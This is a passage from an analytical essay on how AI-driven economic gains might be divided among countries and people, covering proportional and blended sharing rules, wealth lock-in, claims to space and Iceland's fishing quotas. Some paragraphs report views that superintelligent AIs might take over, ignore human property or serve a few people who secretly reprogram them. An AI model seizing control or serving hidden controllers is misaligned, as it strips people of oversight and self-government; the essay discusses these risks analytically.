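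IMF economists Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues estimated these effects in the working paper *The Global Impact of AI* (2025). In their model of the world economy, a country's growth from AI depends on how much of its economy consists of work that AI can affect, how well prepared it is to use AI, and whether it has access to the necessary data and technology. The growth effect in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income countries. Better preparation and access would narrow the difference but probably not remove it.

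The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) reached a similar conclusion for Asia and the Pacific in *The Next Great Divergence* (2025). It estimated that AI could add about two percentage points to the region's annual growth. But the region includes both Singapore and Afghanistan, and the UNDP warned that countries with weak electricity supplies, internet access and skills could fall further behind. That would reverse decades of catching up by many poor countries.

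Newer work mostly supports the same conclusion, though it gives little indication of the size of the effect. Irwin and colleagues expect AI to widen the gap between countries because a few rich countries have most of the advanced chips and the leading developers. They propose that each government tax the use of AI within its borders, so that countries without their own AI companies would receive some revenue. They also cite a 2026 White House report in which estimates of AI's effect on world GDP range from 1 to 45 per cent.

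The table shows what is at stake for a person in a low-income country who now lives on $3 a day. It assumes that, without an agreement, AI raises output in low-income countries by half the percentage it does worldwide, roughly in line with the IMF study. It also assumes that everyone's income there grows at the same rate as national output. The first two rows use growth of 4 and 45 per cent, and the last uses tenfold growth.

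| Increase in world output | No agreement | Proportional rule | Equal amount per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $3.06 a day | $3.12 | $3.53 |
| 45% | $3.68 | $4.35 | $9.00 |
| 900% | $16.50 | $30.00 | $123.00 |

On these assumptions, the proportional rule doubles what low-income countries gain from AI. The reply is therefore sound but incomplete, because dividing the gains equally per person would give those countries more than four times as much as the proportional rule would.

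The forecasts could be wrong about who gains most, because the IMF model and the UNDP report concern AI that spreads through economies much like today's, not AGI. If AGI replaced the workers whose low wages attract factories and call centres to poor countries, some of these countries could become poorer. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote a 2021 warning by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that AI could undo what developing countries have gained from world trade over fifty years. In that case, a proportional share would be even better for them.

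But poor countries might also catch up, as some did between 1980 and 2009. If cheap AI gave them good doctors, teachers and engineers for the first time, output in low-income countries might rise by a larger percentage than output elsewhere. Under the proportional rule, some of their gains would then go to richer countries. About two billion people still have no internet access, so catching up this way would first require a lot of investment.

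### Better than the alternatives and still unfair

Suppose C expects to hold 15 units without an agreement and 100 under the proportional rule. If A will accept nothing else, C should probably sign. A might then say that the division must be fair, since C prefers it to every realistic alternative.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen used the example of a kidnapper to show what is wrong with this kind of reasoning. The kidnapper tells a child's parents that children should be with their parents, that they will get their child back only if they pay, and that they should therefore pay. The conclusion may be good advice, and a family friend could decently offer it. But the kidnapper can't use it to justify the ransom, because it is the kidnapper who makes payment necessary.

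A's refusal to give more is A's own choice, as a kidnapper's demand is, although rich countries that bargain hard are not kidnappers and C would be better off with their offer than without it. The refusal can explain why C accepts 100 units, but it cannot show that C is owed no more than 100. If the only test of fairness were whether C did better than without an agreement, an offer of 16 units would also be fair.

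Some limits are outside A's control. If equal sharing would stop companies from developing useful AI, for example, that would be a reason for a less equal division. Or a government might want to offer more but know that its legislature would refuse. Its negotiators could then recommend the proportional rule as the best available deal while admitting that it was unfair. MacAskill says much the same about his own project. Similarly, Bostrom's comparison of open investment with a national project shows at most which of the two is less unequal.

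If poor countries accept the proportional rule because they have no better option, they have good reason to ask for more when their bargaining position improves. They give up that argument if they accept the rule as fair.

### What poorer countries have asked for

Governments of poorer countries have mostly asked for the means to build and use AI, rather than a fixed share of its profits. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African countries endorsed a declaration calling for a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, financed by governments, companies and philanthropists. In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, called for the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI and for developing countries to have fair access to it. The declaration from India's AI summit in February 2026 took note of a voluntary charter on widening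 access to AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh report that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has also called for a global fund for AI.

None of these proposals would divide the gains by present GDP. African governments have raised past injustice directly, but mostly in a separate debate about reparations. The African Union chose reparations for Africans and people of African descent as its theme for 2025.

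Rachel Adams, who heads a research centre on AI governance in South Africa, connects the two debates in *The New Empire of AI* (2025). She argues that AI is repeating colonial patterns, in which poorer countries supply minerals, data and cheap labour while most of the wealth and power goes elsewhere.

Wiaterek and Snoeij report that these countries care especially about having control over AI and not depending on the United States or China. They also question the word "sharing", because it can make people who helped produce the gains look like recipients of charity. Poorer countries have reason to be cautious about promises to share benefits. Under several health agreements, they let foreign scientists use genetic material from their territory but usually did not receive the promised access to the resulting medical products. A proportional share of AI profits would be worth more to them than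 another such promise if someone could make the richer countries pay it, but they would still be buying their AI from abroad.

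## Whether today's ranking would become permanent

A poor country might accept a proportional share now and plan to catch up later, as some poor countries caught up between 1980 and 2009. But countries and people have so far caught up mostly through work. If AI did all the work, a single division of the gains might permanently determine who was rich and who was poor. This section discusses both people and countries because much of the argument applies to both.

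### How wages narrow the gap between fortunes

Suppose that Ada and Cora sell their houses for 600 and 100 coins and invest the money at 5 per cent a year. If they reinvest everything, Ada has 2,593 coins after 30 years and Cora has 432, so Ada is still six times as rich. Now suppose that each also saves 20 coins a year from her wages. Ada ends with 3,922 coins and Cora with 1,761, so Ada is only 2.2 times as rich. Saving from wages narrows the ratio because 20 coins is a fifth of Cora's original fortune but only a thirtieth of Ada's. If AI took over all paid work, this effect would disappear.

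Without wages, a fortune *x* grows in *t* years to x(1 + sr)ᵗ, where *r* is the yearly return and *s* is the fraction of the return that the owner reinvests. The ratio of Ada's fortune to Cora's is then

(600 / 100) × [(1 + s₁r₁) / (1 + s₂r₂)]ᵗ,

with Ada's figures on top. If they earn the same return and reinvest the same fraction of it, the term in square brackets is 1 and the ratio stays at six forever. Otherwise even a small difference compounds.

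| Yearly return | Fraction reinvested | Ratio after 50 years | Ratio after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for both | All | 6 | 6 |
| 6% for Ada, 5% for Cora | All | 9.6 | 15.5 |
| 20% for both | 90% by Ada, 80% by Cora | 14 | 33 |
| 100% for both | 90% by Ada, 80% by Cora | 90 | 1,337 |

Ada and Cora have the same saving habits in the last two rows, but faster growth makes the difference between them matter far more.

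An equal division would last as long as a proportional one if everyone earned and saved alike, so lock-in is not unique to the proportional rule. Lock-in does make the choice of rule more important, because nobody could later work their way out of a bad start. Applying the proportional rule again to each year's gains would make all fortunes grow at the same rate, so relative gaps would not widen, but nobody could catch up.

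### Laine's essay and Alexander's reply

Rudolf Laine argued in a 2024 essay, *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*, that money would buy results more easily once AI could replace human workers. At present, rich people often struggle to find and hire exceptional people. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before SpaceX began, and Blue Origin had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX has far outperformed it. An AI that worked as a researcher or engineer could be copied, so anyone with enough computing power could have the best. An investment fund could start hundreds of companies run by AI without looking for human founders.

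People without capital would lose their main way of becoming rich and most of their political influence. Governments have had reason to educate their citizens and listen to them because a strong economy and army depended on doing so. A strike would achieve little if AI did the strikers' jobs. Laine also cites historical research which found that large reductions in inequality have followed wars, revolutions, state collapses and plagues, and rarely deliberate policy. His best case is a richer, more unequal and very static version of Norway, where everyone lives well on shared wealth but families owe their importance to what a relative did before AGI.

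The blogger Scott Alexander replied in early 2025 in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. He summarised the argument much as the calculation above does, saying that everyone would have about equally good AI investment advisers, so every fortune would grow at about the same rate. He then gave eight reasons to doubt it. Some would make the question pointless, such as AI killing everyone or people moving into virtual worlds where they could be as rich as they liked. The others are reasons the ranking might change even if property survived.

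Alexander thinks it quite likely that governments would tax large fortunes. Voters may tolerate very rich people while the economy needs investors and entrepreneurs, but they might be less generous to immortal owners who do nothing. The tax would not have to be large, since a fortune that grew one percentage point a year more slowly than the economy would lose half its share of total wealth in about 70 years.

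Large families also break up fortunes. A tycoon with four children leaves each of them a quarter. Very high returns after AGI would keep the heirs rich in absolute terms, but if everyone earned the same returns, each heir would still have only a quarter of the parent's share of the world's wealth. Alexander adds that artificial wombs and robot nannies could let a rich person have thousands of children, but he doubts that this would matter much, because some rich people would not split their fortunes this way.

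He also suggests that the largest gap could open between generations. In his example, investments grow a thousandfold in a year and everyone receives a basic income of $50,000. A person who invests half of it has $25 million a year later, while someone born that year is just starting. After a thousand years, everyone alive at the beginning, rich or poor, might be far wealthier than everyone born since.

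### Trammell and Patel on widening inequality

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel think the ratios would probably widen. Their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) takes up the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow indefinitely because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns.

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. As the rich accumulate capital, each new piece earns less and workers become more valuable, because a worker can use only so many hammers. Inequality from saving alone has therefore tended to correct itself. In rich countries, owners of capital have historically received between 20 and 40 per cent of all income. If robots could use the hammers, the correction would stop, and nearly all income would eventually go to owners.

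Income would then be about as unequal as ownership, which is already far more concentrated than income is. In the United States, the Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house doesn't help produce robots or chips.

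Trammell and Patel write that inequality would at least stop growing if everyone faced the same tax rate, avoided sudden losses or windfalls, saved the same fraction of income and earned the same return. The Gini coefficient for income might then settle at around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Trammell and Patel expect the rich and the poor to save at different rates and earn different returns. Rich people have tended to save more, and some of the fastest-growing companies accept money only from large investors. Private companies held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent today. One reason is that small investors can't easily judge what a secret technology is worth, whereas large ones can pay experts to find out. AI might make such judgements cheaper, but Trammell and Patel doubt that the poor would ever earn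 higher returns than the rich.

Inequality could be extreme without the ranking being permanent. If Cora and Ada both earned a 20 per cent annual return, and Cora reinvested 90 per cent of hers while Ada reinvested only 80 per cent, Cora would overtake Ada in about 105 years. But if Ada's greater wealth let her earn 22.5 per cent, Cora would never gain on her. Trammell and Patel conclude that wealth would end up with those who start rich, save patiently and take the right amount of risk. Anyone who spent their capital could never earn it back, so owners might set up trusts to prevent their heirs from spending it.

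#### Countries and taxes

The consequences for poor countries are worse. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported equipment and methods made their underused workers more productive. Trammell and Patel expect that if production no longer needed workers, countries' incomes per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital per person they started with. Natural resources would help a few countries, such as the Gulf states. But resources bring in only about 5 per cent of world income, and foreigners own much of those in developing countries, including about half of South Africa's.

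Markets would then divide the gains roughly as the proportional rule does, according to how much capital each country already has. A poor country would gain little from a treaty that promised it the share it could expect anyway.

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They would especially tax large inheritances and perhaps require the rich to spend a minimum amount. A consumption tax could also make after-tax incomes more equal, but it might leave ownership, and the power that comes with it, concentrated.

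A single country would struggle to impose such a tax. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one of them raises its tax, so the investor puts all new money into the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after around a decade if the return were 5 per cent, but within a year if it were 100 per cent. The low-tax country could then outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it, and perhaps even threaten them.

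#### Criticisms of the essay

Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in 2026 that unlimited inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises, but objected that they had left several premises unstated, including that people would continue to own the capital. A commenter under their essay made the same objection, arguing that AIs would know far more than people about new kinds of investment, so the human share of all capital could fall to roughly zero. Trammell and Patel's forecast about rich and poor people would then describe only a shrinking part of the economy.

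Mowshowitz also questioned the political assumptions. He expected a democracy that still controlled its economy to tax extreme fortunes heavily. If democracy had failed, whoever held power would decide who owned what. Unlimited inequality therefore requires a government, or something like one, strong enough to protect enormous fortunes but unwilling to tax them. That could happen if the owners ran the government, but the economic model alone can't support this political claim.

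Trammell and Patel accept part of this. They say that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work. They also argue that ordinary people might keep some political power even after nobody needed their work, because they could still cause destruction. The commenter found this unconvincing, since a biological weapon, for example, threatens people more than a state run by machines. A state that feared such weapons might also prefer to have fewer people. If so, citizens would have to secure their political rights before they lost their economic importance.

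### Claims to space in AI 2040

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, described a hopeful future in *AI 2040: Plan A*. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, until 2040. Meanwhile, less advanced AIs make the economy grow very fast. Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that a yearly dividend paid to every citizen rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices.

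An epilogue and a supplement discuss who gets the stars. Alexander says the team kept this material out of the main text because a discussion of how to auction galaxies might put off policymakers in Washington. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a critical post on LessWrong, says that people would receive claims to space widely but could sell them, and that wealthy people would trade assets on Earth for these claims and end up controlling much of space. The post says the epilogue presents the resulting underclass, which would be rich by 2026 standards, as a tolerable drawback of a very good outcome.

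The sales could undo much of an equal division, especially if the claims are worth little. For example, say a proportional division has left countries A, B and C with 600, 300 and 100 units of wealth. Their 10, 30 and 60 inhabitants then get one claim each, and the countries trade until each keeps the same fraction of its wealth in claims. If all the claims together are worth 100 units, A's share of them rises from 10 to 55 per cent and C's falls from 60 to 15, which restores the old ranking. If they are worth 1,000 units, as much as everything on Earth, A and C end with 35 per cent each, and the old ranking largely disappears.

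Some readers of Plan A doubted that many people would sell their shares of space. If everyone received about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. Some owners would also want to keep their part for religious or personal reasons.

The LessWrong post cites a less encouraging precedent from Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed. Ordinary Russians received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people had gained control. People with a dividend of $1.6 million a year would not need cash as badly as those Russians did, but they might still sell their claim to a galaxy for very little if they didn't care much about a place no one could reach for millions of years. The supplement suggests a waiting period before anyone can sell, which would give owners time to find out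 what their claims were worth.

### The harm of a permanent underclass

The LessWrong post rates Plan A as better than at least 95 per cent of the futures its author expects, but objects to treating a permanent underclass as acceptable. Its main argument is that extra years of life may remain valuable, unlike extra rooms in a mansion, which soon stop being worth much. If people eventually live as minds that need energy to run, someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. On this view, the owner of one galaxy would die far earlier because of how wealth happened to be distributed in the decade when AGI arrived.

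This is a good answer to the claim that ratios stop mattering once everyone is rich, but it depends on speculative physics and on how much people value a very long life. Drexler's logarithmic measure implies that each doubling of wealth is worth about the same. Anyone who thinks this is also true of lifespan will be less troubled by the difference between one galaxy and a thousand.

Poor people in rich countries rarely die of famine now, but some still die because they ration their medicine or have no home. The author expects future poverty to be milder but still to cause some deaths that more resources would have prevented. Calling a permanent underclass acceptable is also politically dangerous, because people may repeat the claim and leave out the condition that everyone in it must be rich.

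One reader replied that inequality would grow rather than stay fixed, because the rich would use their wealth to get laws passed in their favour and take more from the poor. The author agreed that this could happen, but argued that a permanent underclass would be bad even if its property were safe.

### The scramble for wealth before AGI

If people expect their present holdings to decide their future, they have reason to grab as much as they can before AGI arrives. The LessWrong post warns that they may take reckless risks, cut corners and oppose safety measures that would delay their profits. According to the post, the supplement to Plan A acknowledges this danger. If people expect bargaining power to determine how the future is divided, they will compete for position when they should be cooperating to make AI safe.

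The incentive to get rich first comes more from the permanence of the ranking than from growth. Suppose Cora could double her 100 coins before investing them. If she goes on earning wages as in the first example, she has 2,193 coins after 30 years instead of 1,761, which is only 25 per cent more. If she earns no wages, she has twice as much as she otherwise would for as long as she reinvests. A person who expects work to disappear therefore has reason to accept greater risks to get rich first.

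Trammell and Patel's advice fits this reasoning. They tell readers who want a sizeable share of the future to accumulate capital early, get into private AI companies and invest with unusual tolerance for risk, even though most who do so will go bust. Each investor might be acting sensibly, but if everyone did the same, they would put more money into AI and rush its development without creating any more top places.

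In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander (2026) argues against scrambling for wealth before AGI. He thinks the people who fear a "permanent underclass" are mostly well-off people in Silicon Valley, who worry about being merely comfortable while others become oligarchs. He considers rule by oligarchs unlikely, and jokes that even then, a billionaire's charity would leave these people owning a moon. He thinks they would do better to spend the last years before AGI on something that future historians might admire. This may reassure a software engineer in San Francisco, but it offers less to someone in Malawi, whose country would have to rely on the winners' generosity without any claim to it.

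Governments can also compete for unowned resources. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that one country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into a lasting one by seizing unowned resources in the solar system. A treaty that set shares by a past reference date would not prevent this, because countries could still take whatever the treaty left out.

The epilogue of Plan A reserves 10 per cent of resources to reward people who acted altruistically. The LessWrong post gives two reasons to doubt that this would improve behaviour: people who fear permanent poverty will probably accumulate what they can rather than hope for a prize, and others will learn to look altruistic.

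### Shares that cannot be sold and release in stages

The post proposes two ways to avoid a permanent underclass without taking anyone's existing wealth. One is to give everyone a share of space that they can never sell, use as collateral or lease for a thousand years. Laws already forbid people to sell their organs or themselves, and Americans cannot sign away their Social Security benefits. Restricting the shares in this way would block some trades that both sides wanted, but the author thinks it is justified for resources that determine how long a person can live.

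A ban on selling shares would be hard to enforce. The post suggests that owners could mine their share and send the output back to Earth. If they could also sell that output, they might sell a million years of it in advance, which is nearly the same as selling the share. The law would have to limit such contracts too. A ban would also do nothing to limit the largest fortunes, although it would protect the smallest.

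The other proposal is to leave most of space unallocated. People might divide everything within 1,000 light-years now, if necessary in a way that reflects present wealth. They would assign each further shell, 1,000 light-years thick, later through a competition or civic process. If stars were spread evenly, the first division would cover only a thousandth of the stars within 10,000 light-years. Because no probe can travel faster than light, the first probes would take at least a thousand years to get from one boundary to the next, which leaves time to correct mistakes. A similar idea in the supplement is to allocate 10 per cent of resources now, 10 per cent in a century, 10 per cent in a millennium, and so on.

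A reader objected that people could win later rounds by making copies of themselves. The author suggested counting all the copies as one person. Early winners might also use their resources to become more capable and win again, so the later rounds would need to adjust for what each contestant already had. Somebody would also have to stop early winners from taking the unallocated stars.

### Whether property rights would survive

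Both the proposals and the fears behind them depend on someone enforcing property rights. In *On Owning Galaxies*, Simon Lermen (2026) sees no reason to expect this after superintelligence. AIs might develop a system of property among themselves, but people would not be part of it. An AI that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it took over. People speeding up AI in the hope of owning galaxies could end up with nothing.

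A commenter under *On Owning Galaxies* thought it would be hard for a company's chief executive to secretly reprogram an AI that followed a published specification. If the specification required the AI to respect the law, property rights might survive. Another reader answered that Stalin had taken power by appointing loyal people to key positions, so an executive might not need to keep the plan secret from the company. Either way, property rights would depend on what the people in charge had built the AI to do.

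A promise of a proportional share would be only as reliable as the system that enforced it. But if property rights failed, a different order could still become permanent, such as rule by the AIs themselves or by the few people they obeyed.

The supplement to Plan A suggests one way to make property last. Every probe sent to another star would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to stop the new colony from seizing what belongs to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) quotes this proposal and adds that the nightwatchman would remain stronger than anyone in the colony and would let probes leave only if they carried a copy of it. Enforcement has to be local because a neighbouring galaxy might not learn of a theft for millions of years.

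Forethought acknowledges that this would be a "lock-in event". People might be stuck with bad rules, and a flaw shared by all the nightwatchmen could put every colony at risk. Forethought therefore recommends reflecting carefully before settling the rules and allowing them to be updated by legitimate vote. It would probably oppose the whole plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow code.

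### Permanent shares for dictatorships

Lermen worries that nobody would honour the promised shares. Perfectly secure shares would create a different danger, because a share guaranteed to a state goes to whoever rules it. Laine notes that only about 13 per cent of the world's people live in liberal democracies. A dictator with a guaranteed part of the gains, or of space, could pay for a robot army and would no longer need workers or soldiers who might rebel. Foreign governments bound by the agreement might have given up the right to interfere.

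Plan A faces this problem because it depends on cooperation with China. In Alexander's account, national leaders keep control of ordinary policy after 2040, while AIs take over the nuclear weapons and stop anyone from staging a coup and launching them. AIs that stopped coups would protect unelected rulers as well as elected ones. Forethought warns that democracies could also become autocratic once governments no longer needed human workers or soldiers.

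Population-based shares would not solve the problem if the money still went to governments, and a populous dictatorship might receive even more. A treaty could pay people directly, but a government with complete control over its territory could take the money from them. Plan A would forbid slavery and torture everywhere. Some of its readers suggested adding a right to leave, which would at least prevent a ruler from keeping subjects by force. But a ruler who no longer depended on subjects for income might not mind if they left.

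## Partial, capped and temporary versions of the rule

Permanent shares are dangerous partly because nobody can correct them later. Governments could weaken the rule by dividing only part of the gains according to present wealth, capping what any party receives, or letting the arrangement expire. The parties are countries, except in the later discussion of companies, where they are shareholders and citizens.

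### The blended rule

A blended rule gives part of the gains by present position and the rest by another criterion, such as population. If party *i* has a fraction wᵢ of present wealth and a fraction pᵢ of the people, its share of the gains is

*k*wᵢ + (1 − *k*)pᵢ,

where *k* is a number from 0 to 1. When *k* is 1, this is the proportional rule, and when *k* is 0, everyone receives the same amount.

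Suppose total wealth grows from 100 to 1,000 units. Country A, with 60 per cent of the initial wealth and 10 per cent of the people, ends with 150 + 450*k*. Country C, with 10 per cent of the wealth and 60 per cent of the people, ends with 550 − 450*k*. Country B has 30 per cent of both, so it ends with 300 whatever *k* is.

| *k* | A ends with | B ends with | C ends with | Per person in A | Per person in C | Gini, counting people |
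|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 300 | 550 | 15 | 9.2 | 0.07 |
| 0.33 | 300 | 300 | 400 | 30 | 6.7 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 375 | 300 | 325 | 37.5 | 5.4 | 0.36 |
| 0.78 | 500 | 300 | 200 | 50 | 3.3 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 600 | 300 | 100 | 60 | 1.7 | 0.65 |

A will sign only if it gets at least what it expects without an agreement. If it expects 500 units, 150 + 450*k* must be at least 500, so *k* must be at least about 0.78. If it expects 300, a *k* of one third is enough. If it expects less than 150, it would accept an equal division per head. If it expects more than 600, no blend will satisfy it.

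The lowest *k* that A will accept is therefore the smallest concession to power needed for an agreement. Someone who thinks A deserves no more than an equal amount per head could still offer it, because C does better with 200 units than with the 15 it might expect if talks fail.

A knows more than anyone else about its own prospects. This is a problem because each extra unit that the others believe A could get alone moves one unit from C to A. If A expects to get 300 units alone but persuades the others that it expects 500, it gains 200 units that would have gone to C.

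Suppose C thinks A's true expectation is equally likely to be 300 or 500, and has to make a single offer. If C offers 500, A accepts and C ends with 200. If C offers 300, it is equally likely to end with 400 or, if A refuses, with 15. The second offer leaves C with slightly more on average, 207.5, but half the time there is no agreement, even though both countries would have gained from one. With logarithmic utility, C would value that gamble at only about 77 units, so it would offer 500. A bluff therefore works best against a country that would be left with very little if the talks failed.

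#### Choosing *k* for real countries

China has 17.5 per cent of the world's people and 19.6 per cent of its GDP at purchasing power parity, so its situation is much like B's. It has little reason to care about *k* if GDP measures present position. Lowering *k* from 1 to 0.5 would cut the American share of the gains from 14.6 to about 9.5 per cent. The same change would raise India's share from 8.2 to 13.2 per cent and that of low-income countries from 4.5 to about 12 per cent.

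The United States might reject all of these if it expected to capture half the gains by acting alone. But if the blend combined population with computing power, of which the United States has 75 per cent, a *k* of about 0.65 would give it half. India would then get at least 6.4 per cent of the gains, and low-income countries at least 7 per cent, even if they had no computing power. A pure GDP rule would give low-income countries only 4.5 per cent. The euro area would get less than 5 per cent, compared with 11.4 per cent by GDP, so Europe would bear much of the cost of satisfying the United States.

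The measure and *k* therefore have to be chosen together. A measure that looks worst for poor countries may leave them better off if it leads the strongest party to accept a large population share.

### Caps and minimum shares

A cap limits what the largest party can receive, as when Intelsat's permanent agreements limited the American vote to 40 per cent. If countries use the proportional rule but allow no country more than 45 per cent of the gains, A gets 405 units instead of 540. If B and C divide A's excess 135 units by population, the three countries end with 465, 345 and 190 units.

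The countries might instead guarantee the poorest a minimum share. Suppose they first set aside 5 units of the gains for each inhabitant of C, or 300 in all, and divide the remaining 600 between A and B in proportion to their wealth. A, B and C would end with 460, 230 and 310 units. A does about as well as under the cap, but B gets a third less than the cap gave it. A country in the middle therefore has reason to support a cap and oppose a minimum, so poor countries can't count on its help just because it is also poorer than A.

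A minimum fixed in units can become useless as the gains grow. If the gains came to 9,000 units, C would receive 900 under the proportional rule anyway, so a guarantee of 300 would add nothing. A minimum set as a percentage avoids this problem. MacAskill's plan, for example, reserves 10 per cent of his project's equity for all countries in good standing.

A cap must also apply to a quantity that the favoured party can't easily disguise. The Windfall Clause, a proposal from researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, would have AI companies promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as 1 per cent of world GDP. Yelizarova argues in *The Missing Institution* that companies could put off reaching the threshold indefinitely by shifting, hiding or reinvesting profits. A large company might also split into several smaller ones, each below the cap.

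If A can veto changes to the agreement, it can block the others from tightening a cap that has become too loose or raising a minimum that has become too small. The veto does less damage if the original agreement adjusts these limits automatically, because A needs the others' consent to stop the adjustment. But if A can also veto the yearly accounts or payments, it can block the cap without amending the agreement.

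### Expiry and compulsory review

An expiry clause ends an arrangement on a set date unless the parties renew it, while a review clause only requires them to reconsider it. If every change needs A's consent, A can reject every proposal at a review and keep its share. The IMF's members review their quotas regularly, but the United States can block any change.

An expiry date can make the veto work against A, because A can block a renewal but can't block the end of the existing rule. Whether it does depends on what happens if nobody agrees on a new rule. If the gains are then divided by population, A has to offer something to keep its larger share. If each country instead keeps whatever it can capture, A may be happy to let the agreement lapse.

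A temporary rule can produce the same totals as a blended one. Suppose the countries divide the first 450 units of gains by wealth and the next 450 by population. They end with 375, 300 and 325, as they do when *k* is one half. But halfway through, A has 330 units and C has 55. A has already received most of what it will get from the agreement, so its reason to withdraw is strongest just when C is due to start catching up. A could also invest its early gains and use the returns to strengthen its position.

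Dividing the first half by population would protect C, which would have 280 units at the halfway point while A had 105. A would then have to trust the others to hand over the larger part of its share later. With a steady blend, neither country has to wait for its part. Releasing the gains in stages, as some writers suggest for resources in space, also limits how much a country can lose from any one broken promise.

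### Fishing quotas in Iceland

Iceland's fishing quotas show how a temporary privilege can become permanent. In 1983, after alarming reports about cod stocks, Iceland's parliament limited catches and gave each vessel a quota based on what it had caught in the previous three years. Parliament adopted this as a temporary measure and renewed it several times. A 1990 law then made the quota system indefinite and allowed holders to sell or lease their quotas, while declaring that the fish belonged to the nation and that quotas did not create a right of ownership.

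Erlingur Haraldsson and Örn Sveinsson were professional fishermen who owned a boat with a permit to fish but no quota. The authorities refused them a quota, so they would have had to pay existing holders for the right to fish. In 2001 they announced that they would fish without a quota, did so, and were convicted. Iceland's Supreme Court upheld their fines in 2003.

They complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, a body of experts that monitors a treaty on civil and political rights. In October 2007 it decided that Iceland had violated their right to equal treatment. The committee accepted that any quota system favours those who hold quotas and that this isn't necessarily discrimination. It also accepted that past catches might have been a reasonable basis for a temporary measure. But the 1990 law had turned a right to use public property into lasting private property. Holders who stopped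 fishing could sell or lease their quotas at market prices instead of returning them to the state for others to use. The committee found no reasonable grounds for giving the original holders this privilege permanently.

Several members dissented. They thought that governments needed wide discretion over economic regulation, which often favours people already in a trade, and that lasting, transferable quotas gave the industry stability and helped to protect the fish. These are serious points, and a company that expects to fish for decades does have more reason to leave enough fish for next year. But they are better arguments for making quotas secure, whoever holds them, than for giving them free to the first holders. The economist Thorvaldur Gylfason writes in *From Natural Resources to Human Rights* that the rulings went against Iceland mainly because it had ignored advice, first published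 by a foreign observer in 1975, to regulate fishing by charging for it.

The committee asked Iceland to compensate the two men and review its quota system. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Iceland Follow-up Jurisprudence* (2008), the government refused in June 2008 to pay compensation because this could lead to many similar claims. It promised a long-term study of the quota system but argued that it could not dismantle the system in six months. It also said that it might be impossible to take quotas back without paying their holders, although it acknowledged that the law might allow it to do so without payment.

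The fishermen replied that the constitution did not require such payment, and that a study was worthless without a plan for change. The Supreme Court had already refused to reopen their case. Committee members disagreed about the remedy, with one recalling that they had called for radical changes and another that they had asked only for a review. Iceland asked for more time in February 2009, after the financial crisis and the fall of its coalition. The committee still described the dialogue as ongoing that year. Iceland continues to manage most of its fishing with tradable quotas.

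People treated the quotas as property despite the legal statement that they were not. Once holders could sell them, many later owners paid the full market price. Taking the quotas away would have hurt these buyers, while some original beneficiaries had already left with their profits. Even people who took the ruling seriously worried about the consequences. Inter Press Service quoted an Icelander named Gislason, who found the committee's conclusion clear but its argument "somewhat lacking", and who feared chaos in the quota system if the courts acquitted the two men.

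A rule for AI gains could avoid part of this problem if every share had an end date from the start, since buyers would pay less for it. Shares could also shrink gradually. If 5 per cent of each holding returned to a common pool every year, a holder would keep about half after 13 years and about a fifth after 30. Nobody would face a sudden loss, and newcomers would not have to wait for one decisive review. But if the largest holders could amend the rule, they would have many years to stop the reductions.

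### Public funds that own AI shares

Two American proposals would apply something like the blended rule to AI companies. Both would give the public a stake through a sovereign wealth fund (a government-owned investment fund) and leave the rest to existing shareholders.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the larger one on 18 June 2026. Under the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the fund would hold 50 per cent of each company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI services, AI data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. According to the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 and give them to the Treasury. It would also have to give the fund matching shares whenever it issued more, so the public stake would not shrink. The bill contains no expiry date.

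OpenAI's proposal is smaller and much less definite. The company's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents its ideas as exploratory and gives no percentage. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes the accompanying paper's call for a fund that gives every citizen a stake. According to a quotation in Futurism, the paper left companies and policymakers to decide how to fund it. The Financial Times put the offer at 5 per cent of OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), which describes the talks as very preliminary. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly wants all leading American developers to give 5 per cent, but Tom's Hardware reported in July that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part.

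If the public receives a fraction *f* of a company, each existing owner keeps 1 − *f* of their former share, so the ratios between owners do not change. If the fund then pays every citizen the same amount, the result is a blended rule with *k* = 1 − *f*. The table shows what happens to a shareholder with $100 in a company, assuming that the transfer does not change the company's value.

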